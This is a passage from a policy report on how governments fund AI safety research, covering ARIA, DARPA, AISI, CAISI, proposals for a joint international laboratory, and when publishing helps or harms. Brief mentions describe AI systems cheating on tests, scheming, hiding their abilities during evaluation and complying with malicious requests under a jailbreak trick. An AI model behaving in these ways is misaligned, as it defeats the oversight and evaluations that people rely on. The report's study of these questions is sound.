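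One kind of certificate assigns a non-negative danger score to every possible state of the grid. Suppose the grid starts with a score of 1, every blackout scores at least 1,000, and under the proposed controls the score never rises on average from one moment to the next. The chance of a blackout ever happening is then at most 1 in 1,000, because a higher chance would push the average score above 1. Finding a suitable score for a large grid may be hopeless by hand, but an AI system can search for one. Checking it is much easier, since the checker only has to look one step ahead from each state. ARIA funds Mirco Giacobbe's team at the University of Birmingham to develop certificates of this kind.

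The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the real world. If the engineers forgot that storms bring down power lines, the proof does not cover storms. Somebody also has to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is safe enough. ARIA funded a separate group of social scientists to study how the people affected could take part in such decisions.

Dalrymple split the programme into three technical areas. The first would produce the mathematical language and the software, the second would train AI systems to use them, and the third would test the results in real industries. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the theory alone, at universities including Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn, and two of the project leaders are independent researchers. ARIA wanted all 22 to produce a single result together, a definition of the language about as long as a dissertation. Winners of a grant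 competition rarely have to do this, and can each publish their own theory and ignore the others. By September 2026 at least seven of the 22 projects had closed, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

ARIA planned to fund three to six teams, with £14.2 million in total, to work on the software platform and the tools people would use to work with it, and to decide after 12 months whether the teams should continue (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*). About ten teams shared £5.4 million for early work on applications. The largest single award, £18 million, was for the machine learning.

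### How the plan changed

ARIA (2025) planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to one organisation. The organisation had to be a non-profit with unusually strong governance and security, because ARIA thought the technology could matter worldwide. ARIA had already offered grants to up to five teams of one or two people to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, which were due on 1 October 2025.

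Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that the competition would probably produce no winner. Ordinary AI models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, the chief executive at the time approved the idea on a call, and they cancelled the competition. Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

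ARIA then changed the applications too. The third technical area was meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than an open chat service, in the hope that companies would not release risky dual-use systems to everybody, but they did. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on grids, supply chains and similar systems, let the first round finish, and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

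In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to the mathematical tools. Ammann also concedes that countries are less likely to agree in time on the use of gatekeepers, so the programme tries instead to make society more resilient to powerful AI. By November 2026, teams could apply at any time to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). The programme ends in late 2027.

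The episode is good evidence that a director can move money quickly. ARIA avoided spending £18 million on specialised models that ordinary ones would probably have overtaken. If all five teams took part with two people each, the abandoned proposals used up 35 person-months of work, a small loss by comparison, although applicants without one of the early grants bore their own costs.

Safeguarded AI also shows the main weakness of a directed programme, which is that it depends on one view of the future. Dalrymple's plan assumed slower progress in AI and more restraint from companies, and both assumptions failed within two years. The Alignment Project spread a smaller sum over 60 projects, so no single wrong forecast could undermine most of them. The people who designed Safeguarded AI also decided that a third of it was no longer worth doing. They explained their reasons publicly but did not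 need an outside panel to agree.

The tools are open-source or under similarly permissive licences by default, while the applications may include private or sensitive parts. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use the tools to train their next models, since an AI system can cheat on a set of tests more easily than it can fool a proof checker. This capability spillover is intended, and it is easier to defend than most because the models would be learning to write software that provably works. But the same tools produce counterexamples when a proof fails, and a counterexample can help an attacker find a flaw.

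Some of the programme's research could also help with governance. The revised plan includes research on how one party could prove that a system meets a specification without revealing private information about it. Two governments checking each other's compliance with an AI agreement would face much the same problem.

### Scaling Trust

ARIA's second programme in this area, Scaling Trust, has £49.8 million to build tools that let AI agents deal safely with agents they have no reason to trust. For example, an agent negotiating a purchase with another company's agent should get a good price without revealing its owner's budget. However, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) tells applicants that the programme is "not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage.

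The programme has three parts: building tools, theoretical research, and an online "Arena" where agents from anywhere in the world will compete for an initial £8 million in prizes. The Arena scores each agent on whether it finishes its task and keeps to its security rules. Some entrants will only try to make other agents break their rules. In its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), ARIA planned to test the tools in the Arena every quarter and adjust the programme according to the results.

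ARIA requires the tools and theory teams to release all the software they produce under two standard open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone use it, including in commercial products. ARIA requires this because if the tools are private, other developers will not adopt them and the programme will fail. Teams keep what they owned before, and in exceptional cases they can ask ARIA not to publish a result. Arena competitors may keep their methods secret during a season, but a winner must publish its agent to collect the prize. This rule can get openness from companies that would not accept a publication clause in advance, although a company with a valuable enough agent can decline the prize.

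After experts inside and outside ARIA give independent opinions on each proposal, the programme director picks a set of projects that work well together. The timetable allowed six weeks for applications and about eleven more to review them and sign contracts. ARIA does not give rejected applicants feedback or let winners negotiate the standard terms. By October 2026 it had seven teams working on tools, one more than the most it had expected. It had only two working on theory, where it had hoped for three research centres and at least four smaller teams (ARIA's *Funded projects*). ARIA now accepts proposals throughout the year and makes awards every quarter.

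### DARPA's attempt to build proofs into AI

DARPA's current CLARA programme has a similar aim to Safeguarded AI. Machine learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, can handle almost any subject but makes mistakes that are hard to explain. Automated reasoning, an older branch of AI, applies explicit rules and can prove each conclusion, but only on narrow subjects. Developers often attach a rule-checker to a finished model. DARPA's *CLARA* describes this as a limited safeguard and proposes building both techniques into a single system.

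Benjamin Grosof, a specialist in automated reasoning, manages the programme. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) lists military targeting, supply chains, medicine and finance among the programme's uses. In targeting, a built-in rule might forbid a strike too close to a school bus.

The main difficulty is the amount of computing. To reason about 600 statements that may each be true or false, a system could in principle need a separate probability for each of the 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 180 digits. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the system needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, probabilities. CLARA's teams have to find such structure in real problems, and the method gives wrong answers if groups that look independent actually depend on each other.

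Grosof set pass-or-fail targets. In the first 15 months, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. People must be able to verify every output, and the system must make no more errors than the best existing one. In the next nine months, the team must add a third technique and show that its system learns from less data than rival systems. A separate group checks the results. DARPA can set such targets because it has limited the problem to systems whose correct behaviour people can write down as rules. This limit excludes much of what worries safety researchers about general-purpose AI.

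Each team can receive up to $2 million over the two years, including $60,000 if it wins both of the programme's competitions. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) says that the agency will not supply AI models and that teams must pay for computing from their own budgets. A budget of $2 million is too small to train anything like a leading model, so even a successful team will not show whether its method works at that scale.

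CLARA is fairly open for a military programme. DARPA wants the software to be open-source and strongly prefers public data. It also confirmed that Chinese citizens on US work visas can fill key roles. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes a second programme, which looks for mathematical ways to predict what generative AI can and cannot do.

### AISI's own researchers

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the grant schemes described earlier, but it is known mainly for research by its own staff. It employs more than 100 technical specialists. Its £360 million would come to about £90 million a year if spread evenly over the four years of the spending review. It has priority access to the UK's public AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 specialised chips.

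AISI can also test models before their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed this in 2024, and AISI published reports on the results with its American counterpart. The companies agreed to the testing voluntarily, so they can limit how thoroughly AISI's researchers examine their models.

The persuasion study in *Science* is an example of what a government laboratory can do. AISI's researchers and their university partners had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about political questions, 707 in all, and measured how far the conversations changed people's opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and choosing its instructions well increased it by up to 27%. The team also checked 466,769 factual claims made by the models. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate,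 a finding that a company selling a persuasive chatbot would have little reason to fund.

Nobody outside AISI can calculate what share of its work becomes public. Outsiders can count its papers, blog posts and open-source testing software, but they cannot count the results it gives privately to companies or other parts of government. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a company needs time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it.

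A government laboratory can start a study without first writing a call for proposals, which matters because tests quickly become too easy for new AI models. AISI built a new and harder "cyber range", a simulated computer network for AI systems to attack. Kovacs (2026) reported in December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the range in its first round. An outside team with a one-year grant to build the same test would have had to start again at once, and might have needed a new grant.

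### US CAISI and the attempt to put it into law

The American centre, US CAISI, has a similar job and much less money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AISI's average of £90 million is about $120 million, twelve times as much.

US CAISI has done useful research on that budget. In September 2025, before it stopped publishing research, it released a comparison of DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The finding is important for anyone considering DeepSeek. But the centre also has orders to promote American technology, so readers have reason to want a laboratory without such orders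 to repeat the test.

A commerce secretary created US CAISI, so a commerce secretary could also close it. In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted to make the centre's position more secure, passing the AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to 0, according to the House Science Committee. The act would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said that funding should perhaps exceed even the proposed increases (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

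The bill would direct the centre to measure the risks of the most advanced AI systems and help government and outside organisations exchange information, according to a summary from Congresswoman Foushee, one of its two sponsors (Office of Congresswoman Foushee, 2026). It would also allow the centre to work with safety institutes abroad. The summary does not mention a duty to publish, such as the one Congress gave NASA in 1958. The other sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had included a section on the centre in a much wider draft law earlier the same month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026).

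The full House, the Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill, though the committee's unanimous vote is a good sign. Even if enacted, the bill would only set the maximum Congress may provide. The centre would receive money only once Congress included it in an annual spending law, which could provide less than the authorised amount.

The CAISI+ proposal estimates that an expanded centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. The House bill would authorise $120 million over six years, an average of $20 million a year, which is less than a third of the lower estimate. AISI's budget for a single year is about as large as the bill's six-year total. That budget falls within the proposal's range, which suggests that the estimate is realistic for a laboratory that tests leading models thoroughly.

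### Canada, the EU and China

Canada's AI safety institute, which started in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, uses both academic and government researchers. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that runs international science programmes, funds projects that academics propose. The National Research Council, the government's research agency, works on questions the government sets. This arrangement protects some of the money from ministers' changing priorities, but C$10 million a year is not much to divide between two programmes.

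The European Union's AI Office buys research to help it enforce the AI Act. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million, in six parts, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and people losing control of AI systems. Contractors have to deliver what the Office ordered, such as a method for testing a particular risk, so they have less freedom than researchers funded by grants. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, so the Office, unlike AISI, does not have to rely on a company's goodwill.

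China also pays for safety research, and some of it is public. In July 2025, the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory published a large set of risk tests on Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and the models' ability to copy themselves. Researchers sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached a red zone, but most reached yellow for persuasion and manipulation. The seven areas are close to those that British and American testers use, so scientists in the three countries could compare methods even if their governments share little else. But a state-backed laboratory in China is unlikely to publish findings that embarrass the government, and foreign readers cannot tell what it has left out.

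### How the structures compare

A directed programme suits a goal that people can state precisely, such as building software with a proof of its security. Grants suit questions that researchers disagree about how to start on. Testing the newest models calls for a government laboratory, because companies are more willing to show an unreleased model to one trusted institute than to dozens of universities. The UK nearly has all three, and a country with enough money should have them all.

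| Structure | Who chooses the questions | Speed | Independence | Model access | Usual openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive grants (Alignment Project) | The funder sets topics and researchers propose projects | About seven months from call to first winners | High once the grant starts, though the funder can end it | Usually public or open-weight models | High, since academics want to publish |
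| Directed programme (ARIA, DARPA) | The programme director | About four months from call to contract at ARIA, and quick to change course | Moderate, as teams serve the director's plan | Teams mostly arrange their own | High for tools, lower for commercial or military uses |
| Government laboratory (AISI, US CAISI) | The laboratory's leaders, within a remit set by ministers | Can start at once | Independent of any one company but exposed to politics | Best, including some unreleased models, if companies agree | Varies from frequent publication at AISI to none lately at US CAISI |
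| Research contracts (EU AI Office) | The office that buys the work | Slow to buy, with fixed deadlines afterwards | Low for the contractor | The Commission can demand it by law | Depends on the contract |
| Mixed programme (Canada) | Academics for one part, the government for the other | Varies by part | Higher in the academic part | Mostly public or open-weight models | High in the academic part |

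## Proposals for a joint international laboratory

Few governments can afford grants, a directed programme and a well-equipped laboratory of their own, but several could share the cost of one laboratory. People who suggest this usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to build machines too expensive for any one of them. CERN has 24 member countries and researchers of more than 100 nationalities, according to *Frontier AI initiative* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank that supports the idea.

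### Three projects under one name

Some supporters of a CERN for AI want a large shared computer that scientists in the member countries could use for any AI research. Others want a laboratory that does only safety research, mostly on models that companies have built. The most ambitious want one joint project to build the most advanced AI systems itself.

A shared computer would be the easiest to set up, but it is not a public good. While one team is using a chip, nobody else can. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the owner can also lock people out of a data centre much more easily than out of data, algorithms or trained models. The case for public money therefore depends on who gets the computing time and what they have to publish afterwards.

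A safety laboratory could publish much of what it learned, but it would need the companies' permission to study their best models. A project that built its own models would not need permission, but it would have to keep most outsiders away from the model weights because other governments would want to steal them.

### The AI Safety Project

In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed a safety-only laboratory called the AI Safety Project. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and two had ties to OpenAI, companies the laboratory would depend on.

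The laboratory would have its own engineers and a lot of computing power. It would study how to measure dangerous abilities and unreliable behaviour, how to train models to have less of both, and how to release models safely, including monitoring them and responding to accidents. Ho and colleagues hoped that its prestige and equipment would attract scientists who would not otherwise work on safety. They modelled the laboratory on CERN and ITER but did not think governments alone should run it, because much of the expertise is in companies and non-profit organisations.

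The proposed laboratory's expected founders were those most worried about the risks, such as the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would widen later, so that developers around the world would recognise and use the research. The American government is a less likely founder now than it was in 2023, because its testing centre has stopped publishing research.

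Under a rule proposed in a footnote, the laboratory would publish findings that matter for safety, while its members would jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. The commercial rights give countries a reason to join and pay, since governments that stay out can read the safety findings for free. But one method can belong in both groups. Training from human feedback began as safety research and became part of very profitable products. Under this rule, the members would have had to decide whether to give it away or license it before anyone knew what it was worth.

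Ho and colleagues raise two problems with their own plan. One is that the laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies. Researchers may do better work close to the people who build the models, and a company that loses its safety staff has fewer people to object when something looks wrong. Ho and colleagues suggest that company researchers could hold a second post at the laboratory or advise it. That would keep them in touch with both places, but some would be testing models on the public's behalf while earning a salary from the developer.

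The other problem is security. The laboratory would have no legal power to demand models, so it would get them through agreements with the developers. Anyone with deep access to a model might copy its weights, train an imitation on its answers, or work out how to build a similar one. Developers would be reluctant to take that risk with their most valuable property. Dangerous knowledge could also spread to every member country.

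Ho and colleagues propose reducing the risk by limiting membership, dividing up sensitive information, controlling what each researcher can do with a model and reviewing work internally. Different kinds of research also need different access. A team can develop tests, or attack a model to find its weaknesses, through the same kind of online access that customers have. Studying a model's internal workings requires the weights, but an older model may be good enough. The laboratory could start that work on open-weight models without asking any company for access.

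The security problem looks harder to solve than the staffing problem. A laboratory with money can train new researchers, but it cannot make companies trust it with unreleased models. The proposed safeguards also conflict with the aim of wide membership. If only a few countries can see a model, scientists elsewhere have to accept results they cannot repeat. Ho and colleagues left open whether the AI Safety Project would be the best way to make AI safer.

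### What CERN's treaty requires

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, requires that the laboratory's results be "published or otherwise made generally available". It limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work, and requires it to have "no concern with work for military requirements". The original version specifies research on high-energy particles.

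These rules are stricter than NASA's duty to share information as widely as is "practicable and appropriate", because the clause on results makes no exception for sensitive ones. CERN can accept this because few of its results are sensitive. Nobody can turn the mass of a newly discovered particle into a weapon or a product, and repeating the discovery would require an enormous accelerator. CERN also runs its own accelerators, so it does not need a company's permission to publish its results.

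An AI laboratory that copied the publication rule could soon make a finding that was dangerous to publish. Its researchers might, for example, discover a short piece of text that made most chatbots explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Anyone could use the text the day it was published, but withholding it until companies had fixed their models would break the treaty. The founders would need to write an exception for such findings, narrow enough that officials could not use it to withhold results that were merely embarrassing.

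The military rule would be even harder to copy. A laboratory could refuse money and orders from defence ministries, but it could not stop armies from using what it published. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is as useful for planning air strikes as for answering customers' questions. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon also requires weapons experts, many of whom work for governments under secrecy rules. AISI already has a partnership with the British defence ministry's science laboratory, a kind of partnership that CERN's treaty might not allow.

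### Laboratories that would build advanced AI

The most detailed European plan is CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, from early 2025. It proposes a laboratory that could eventually build the most advanced AI systems in the world. The laboratory would research how to understand AI systems and make them reliable, scale up the methods that worked, apply them to social problems and develop better hardware.

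Part of the money would go to programme directors, who would fund teams at universities and companies much as ARIA does. The rest would pay for permanent in-house staff to do research that needs more security. The first members would be EU countries and close partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later at a lower tier, without access to sensitive technology. A board of member countries would make the final decisions, advised by one expert group on the laboratory's mission and another on whether to scale up and release its systems.

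CFG put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, or roughly $11–13 billion a year at the July 2026 exchange rate. Anthropic spent about that much in 2025. The estimate seems reasonable for a laboratory that trains leading models, but one that did only safety research could cost much less. CFG expected the laboratory to earn some of its income by licensing technology and renting out computers. Licensing would give it a financial reason to keep its best results private, which public funding is supposed to prevent.

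A centralised national project would be far more closed. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken control of the country's most advanced AI development and combined it in one project. She discusses only how to make such a project less dangerous, without saying whether the government should create one. A common argument for centralising is that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing their model weights, and she cites supporting research by RAND, an American think tank.

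In her design, technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals. They would also report each time they increased a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings could go through a system like CRITIC, which has carried intelligence alerts to the US president since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of a new model. Staff with safety concerns could stay anonymous by having a representative argue for them.

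These measures would help officials, but no one else, learn about a problem quickly. Outside scientists could not check claims that a model was safe, and the board would depend heavily on what the staff chose to report. In return, the project's safety researchers could study the newest models every day without negotiating with a company. As with any secret research, the project's supporters would have to name the harm that secrecy prevented, such as the theft of a model that could attack power grids.

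Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leaders to be ready to give up the race if they find they cannot build such AI safely. That may be the hardest part to carry out, because a government would probably create the project to win it.

### What exists by December 2026

On 2 December 2026 seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission. Governments will contribute time on public computers. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. The laboratory starts with more than €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on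 AI frontier research lab*.

EFAI therefore funds research, but so far there is little sign that much of it will be on safety. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (MLex) lists the early priorities as AI agents, learning by trial and reward, AI for machines such as robots, and "world models", which predict how an environment will change. The founders' main aim is to depend less on American and Chinese technology. At the Paris summit where they launched it, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that both countries had restricted access to advanced technologies in the past year (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*).

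CFG was more hopeful about the project while it was still in preparation, because the organisers had promised models that were "more reliable" as well as more capable. It urged them to focus on AI that people can understand and control. It also noted that they planned to hand successful work to private investors, which might create European companies but could also turn publicly supported research into private property.

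EFAI's budget is about 3% of what CFG wanted for a CERN for AI, too little to compete for long with the largest companies. CFG says the cost of developing a leading model grows 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, if one cost €1 billion in 2027, its equivalent in 2029 would cost more than €12 billion. EFAI has a better chance looking for new kinds of AI that need less computing power. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written article from a French trade publication, puts EFAI's allocation at 100 million hours of chip time a year. If that is right, EFAI could keep about 11,400 chips running around the clock.

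*Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that EFAI's organisers announced the plan in November 2025 and intended to launch in late March 2026. They missed that date by eight months. If EFAI opens on its current schedule, it will still have taken only about a year and a half, compared with the 21 years ITER's members needed to agree a treaty.

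The EU is spending far more on shared computing. In July 2026 the Commission offered €10 billion for seven AI "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Companies, universities and public authorities will be able to use them for running AI products as well as for research, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The combined €30 billion would match CFG's lower estimate for a complete CERN for AI, but it pays for buildings and machines, so safety researchers will benefit only if they get computing time.

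Government AI institutes already work together without a joint laboratory. Their international network mainly compares testing methods. The Alignment Project goes further. It is a British-led fund, backed by the Canadian and Australian institutes, that pays for research in eight countries. It is much smaller than EFAI, but all of its money is for making AI safe.

Other international efforts have not gone beyond talks. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for compulsory testing of advanced models before release, with outside experts given enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and call governments together when AI crossed agreed danger levels. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the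 signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan or India. The three requirements she describes concern testing, coordination and oversight, and none commits the signatories to pay for research.

The United States and China agreed that same month to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Neither step commits them to fund joint research. The channel could still help scientists if the two governments let them see the reports.

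### What rivals could study together

A joint laboratory that included both the United States and China would be much harder to arrange than a European one, but the two countries could cooperate on particular topics. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares the risks in four areas of research. It warns that countries could reveal national secrets by sharing tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For example, a good test question about a pathogen shows which step the government thinks would stop an attacker, and the marking guide may explain how to get past it.

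Rival governments could share the method of such a test while each writes its own questions and keeps them secret. They could agree on how many attempts a model gets, how to compare its help with that of an ordinary internet search, and how to tell whether it is hiding its abilities.

Ways to verify an AI agreement are probably the most promising topic, because both sides have to trust the tools. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would need a device that could confirm how much computing the other's data centres had used, without revealing what it was used for. If American engineers designed the device alone, China would suspect a hidden spying function, and the United States would suspect the same of a Chinese device. Engineers from both countries could design it together and inspect every part. Computing is sensible to check because, as Sastry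 and colleagues note, large data centres are easy to detect and their use is easy to measure. Even Hastings-Woodhouse, whose imagined project would be under American government control, recommends international work on verification standards.

Shared designs also make it easier to look for ways to cheat, so the partners should rely only on a device that still works when the people it monitors know exactly how it was built.

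Experts disagree more about whether to share methods for making AI behave as intended. A more obedient model is safer, but it is also a better product and perhaps a better weapon. If a rival's AI has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost your country $1 trillion, and your method would halve that chance, sharing the method would save your country $5 billion a year on average. Sharing is worthwhile if helping the rival's companies and armed forces would cost your country less than that.

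Nobody knows the true figures, and much of the disagreement comes from different guesses. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that uncontrolled AI could threaten everyone wherever it was built, which is a reason to share the method. People who think loss of control is very unlikely, or that military advantage matters most, will want to keep it in their own country. The answer can also depend on the method. A method for detecting when a model is lying may give a rival little military help, while one for training a model to complete long tasks reliably could give a lot.

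Membership is disputed in a similar way. Ho and colleagues suggest that a separate body for developing and distributing advanced AI exclude states likely to use it for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that accept common safety rules. Excluding a rival protects the technology but leaves out a country whose accidents could harm all the members.

Scientists do not have to wait for governments to settle this. An American team and a Chinese team could each download the same open-weight model, run the same test for deceptive behaviour in their own laboratories, and publish their results. Neither team would have to hand over a model or let the other into its laboratory. If the results differed, the teams could find out why before their governments relied on such a test in an agreement.

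## When publishing helps and when it harms

A laboratory that publishes a result gives it to critics, companies, voters, attackers and foreign governments at the same time. Most AI safety research helps people who want to prevent harm much more than people who want to cause it, so a public programme should normally publish. The difficult cases involve weaknesses that nobody can fix quickly, questions from tests still in use, and details about weapons.

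### What publication can achieve

Publishing lets outsiders find errors, and Bostrom suggests in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that this may help safety research more than other AI research. A developer that overestimates a model's abilities soon finds out, because the model fails at its tasks, but it may get no such correction if it overestimates the model's safety. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's optimism.

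Publishing AI tests gives critics much more scope to scrutinise them. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, for example, reports criticism of tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. One critic objected to researchers who announce a discovery after seeing bad behaviour in response to a single instruction, without asking how likely that behaviour is. Another, Harry Mayne of Oxford University, was working with AISI researchers on a review of 445 AI tests.

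But publication only makes checking possible. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small and one person did the coding, so the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for a field where companies may decide whether to release a model based on such claims. Funders that want to find errors should therefore pay people to check published work.

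Publication also lets every developer adopt a fix, if one exists. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks. Half of the papers released their code or prompts. Only eight took a specific step to help defenders, such as reporting a weakness, limiting access to a tool or giving advice tailored to language models. Such steps were equally rare among papers that released their material and those that withheld it, at four out of 27 in each group.

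Voters need published results to judge their government, because otherwise they can't tell whether a testing centre is doing excellent work or none at all. A centre can usually publish a good deal without giving away its tests. In 2026, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. Defenders learned how capable the model was without needing the details of the simulation.

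Finally, researchers need publications for their careers. Bostrom notes that they prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputations, and that this probably matters most to the most talented young people. A public laboratory could test this claim by recording how many applicants turn it down, or how many staff leave, because of limits on publication. The same incentive is a good reason not to leave the decision to publish a dangerous paper entirely to its author.

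### What can go wrong

Publishing some results may help attackers more than defenders. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) singles out biology as a field where openness may not favour defence. It cites the 2011 dispute over H5N1 bird flu experiments as a precedent for limiting what scientists publish. AI could make such disputes more common by producing dangerous findings faster than anyone can review them.

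Companies can also prepare for a test they have seen. The AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and aimed to publish only some of its results. Developers may also spoil a published test by accident, because they train models on nearly all the text they can find, which can include the test and its answers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that this is likely even when developers act in good faith, and advises test makers to keep some questions back.

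Keeping a test secret also has drawbacks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that whoever holds a private test decides who may take it and how to score it, and everyone else has to trust that judgement. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) adds that hiding the questions prevents only one cause of misleading scores. The result also depends on the software around the model and on how hard the testers tried to get a good answer, so a laboratory should publish those details even if it keeps the questions private. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, releasing questions in a form that people can use for testing but models cannot learn from.

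Models may learn behaviour, as well as answers, from what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then gave them situations with one acceptable action and one harmful one. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI cut this to 31%, while adding invented documents about badly behaved AI, as about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%.

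It would be a mistake to stop publishing research on AI misbehaviour because of this. Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked far better than removing text, reducing harmful choices to 9%. The extra bad examples made no difference on topics the invented documents did not cover. After the usual further training, the model given the extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. Developers can also filter their own training data, so scientists do not have to censor the literature for them.

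The last worry is that a result will help a rival state, though sometimes a government should want it to. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Both countries wanted to prevent accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

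Some methods for testing AI are harder to share safely. To find out the most a model can do, testers use techniques that improve its performance. For example, telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some products. A rival that learned a better technique of this kind could use it to improve its own models.

### Bostrom on openness and the race

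In 2017, when the leading AI companies regularly published their latest work, Bostrom distinguished between several things they could be open about. His main concern was openness about source code and scientific ideas. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the leader's advantage shrinks.

A developer with a small lead may be unable to take safety precautions without losing it. In one of Bostrom's examples, a developer needs six months of extra work to make an otherwise finished system controllable. With a year's lead, it can do the work and still be first, but with only two months' lead, it has to skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake. The same problem arises if a safeguard makes the system slower. The more competitors there are near the front, the harder it also is for all of them to agree to wait.

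Bostrom did see advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and a developer that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to rush. A project could also publish freely while advanced AI is still far off and become more secretive later, since the early ideas would spread anyway. But a promise to share does little good if the developer can withdraw it just when sharing starts to matter.

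Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. That supports most of what a public safety programme would publish. A paper on how to detect deception, for example, does not usually shorten any developer's lead. The race is also already close, with open-weight models only months behind closed ones in AISI's hacking tests, so one more paper can tighten it only slightly. The exception is safety research that also makes models more capable.

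### How much safety research raises capabilities

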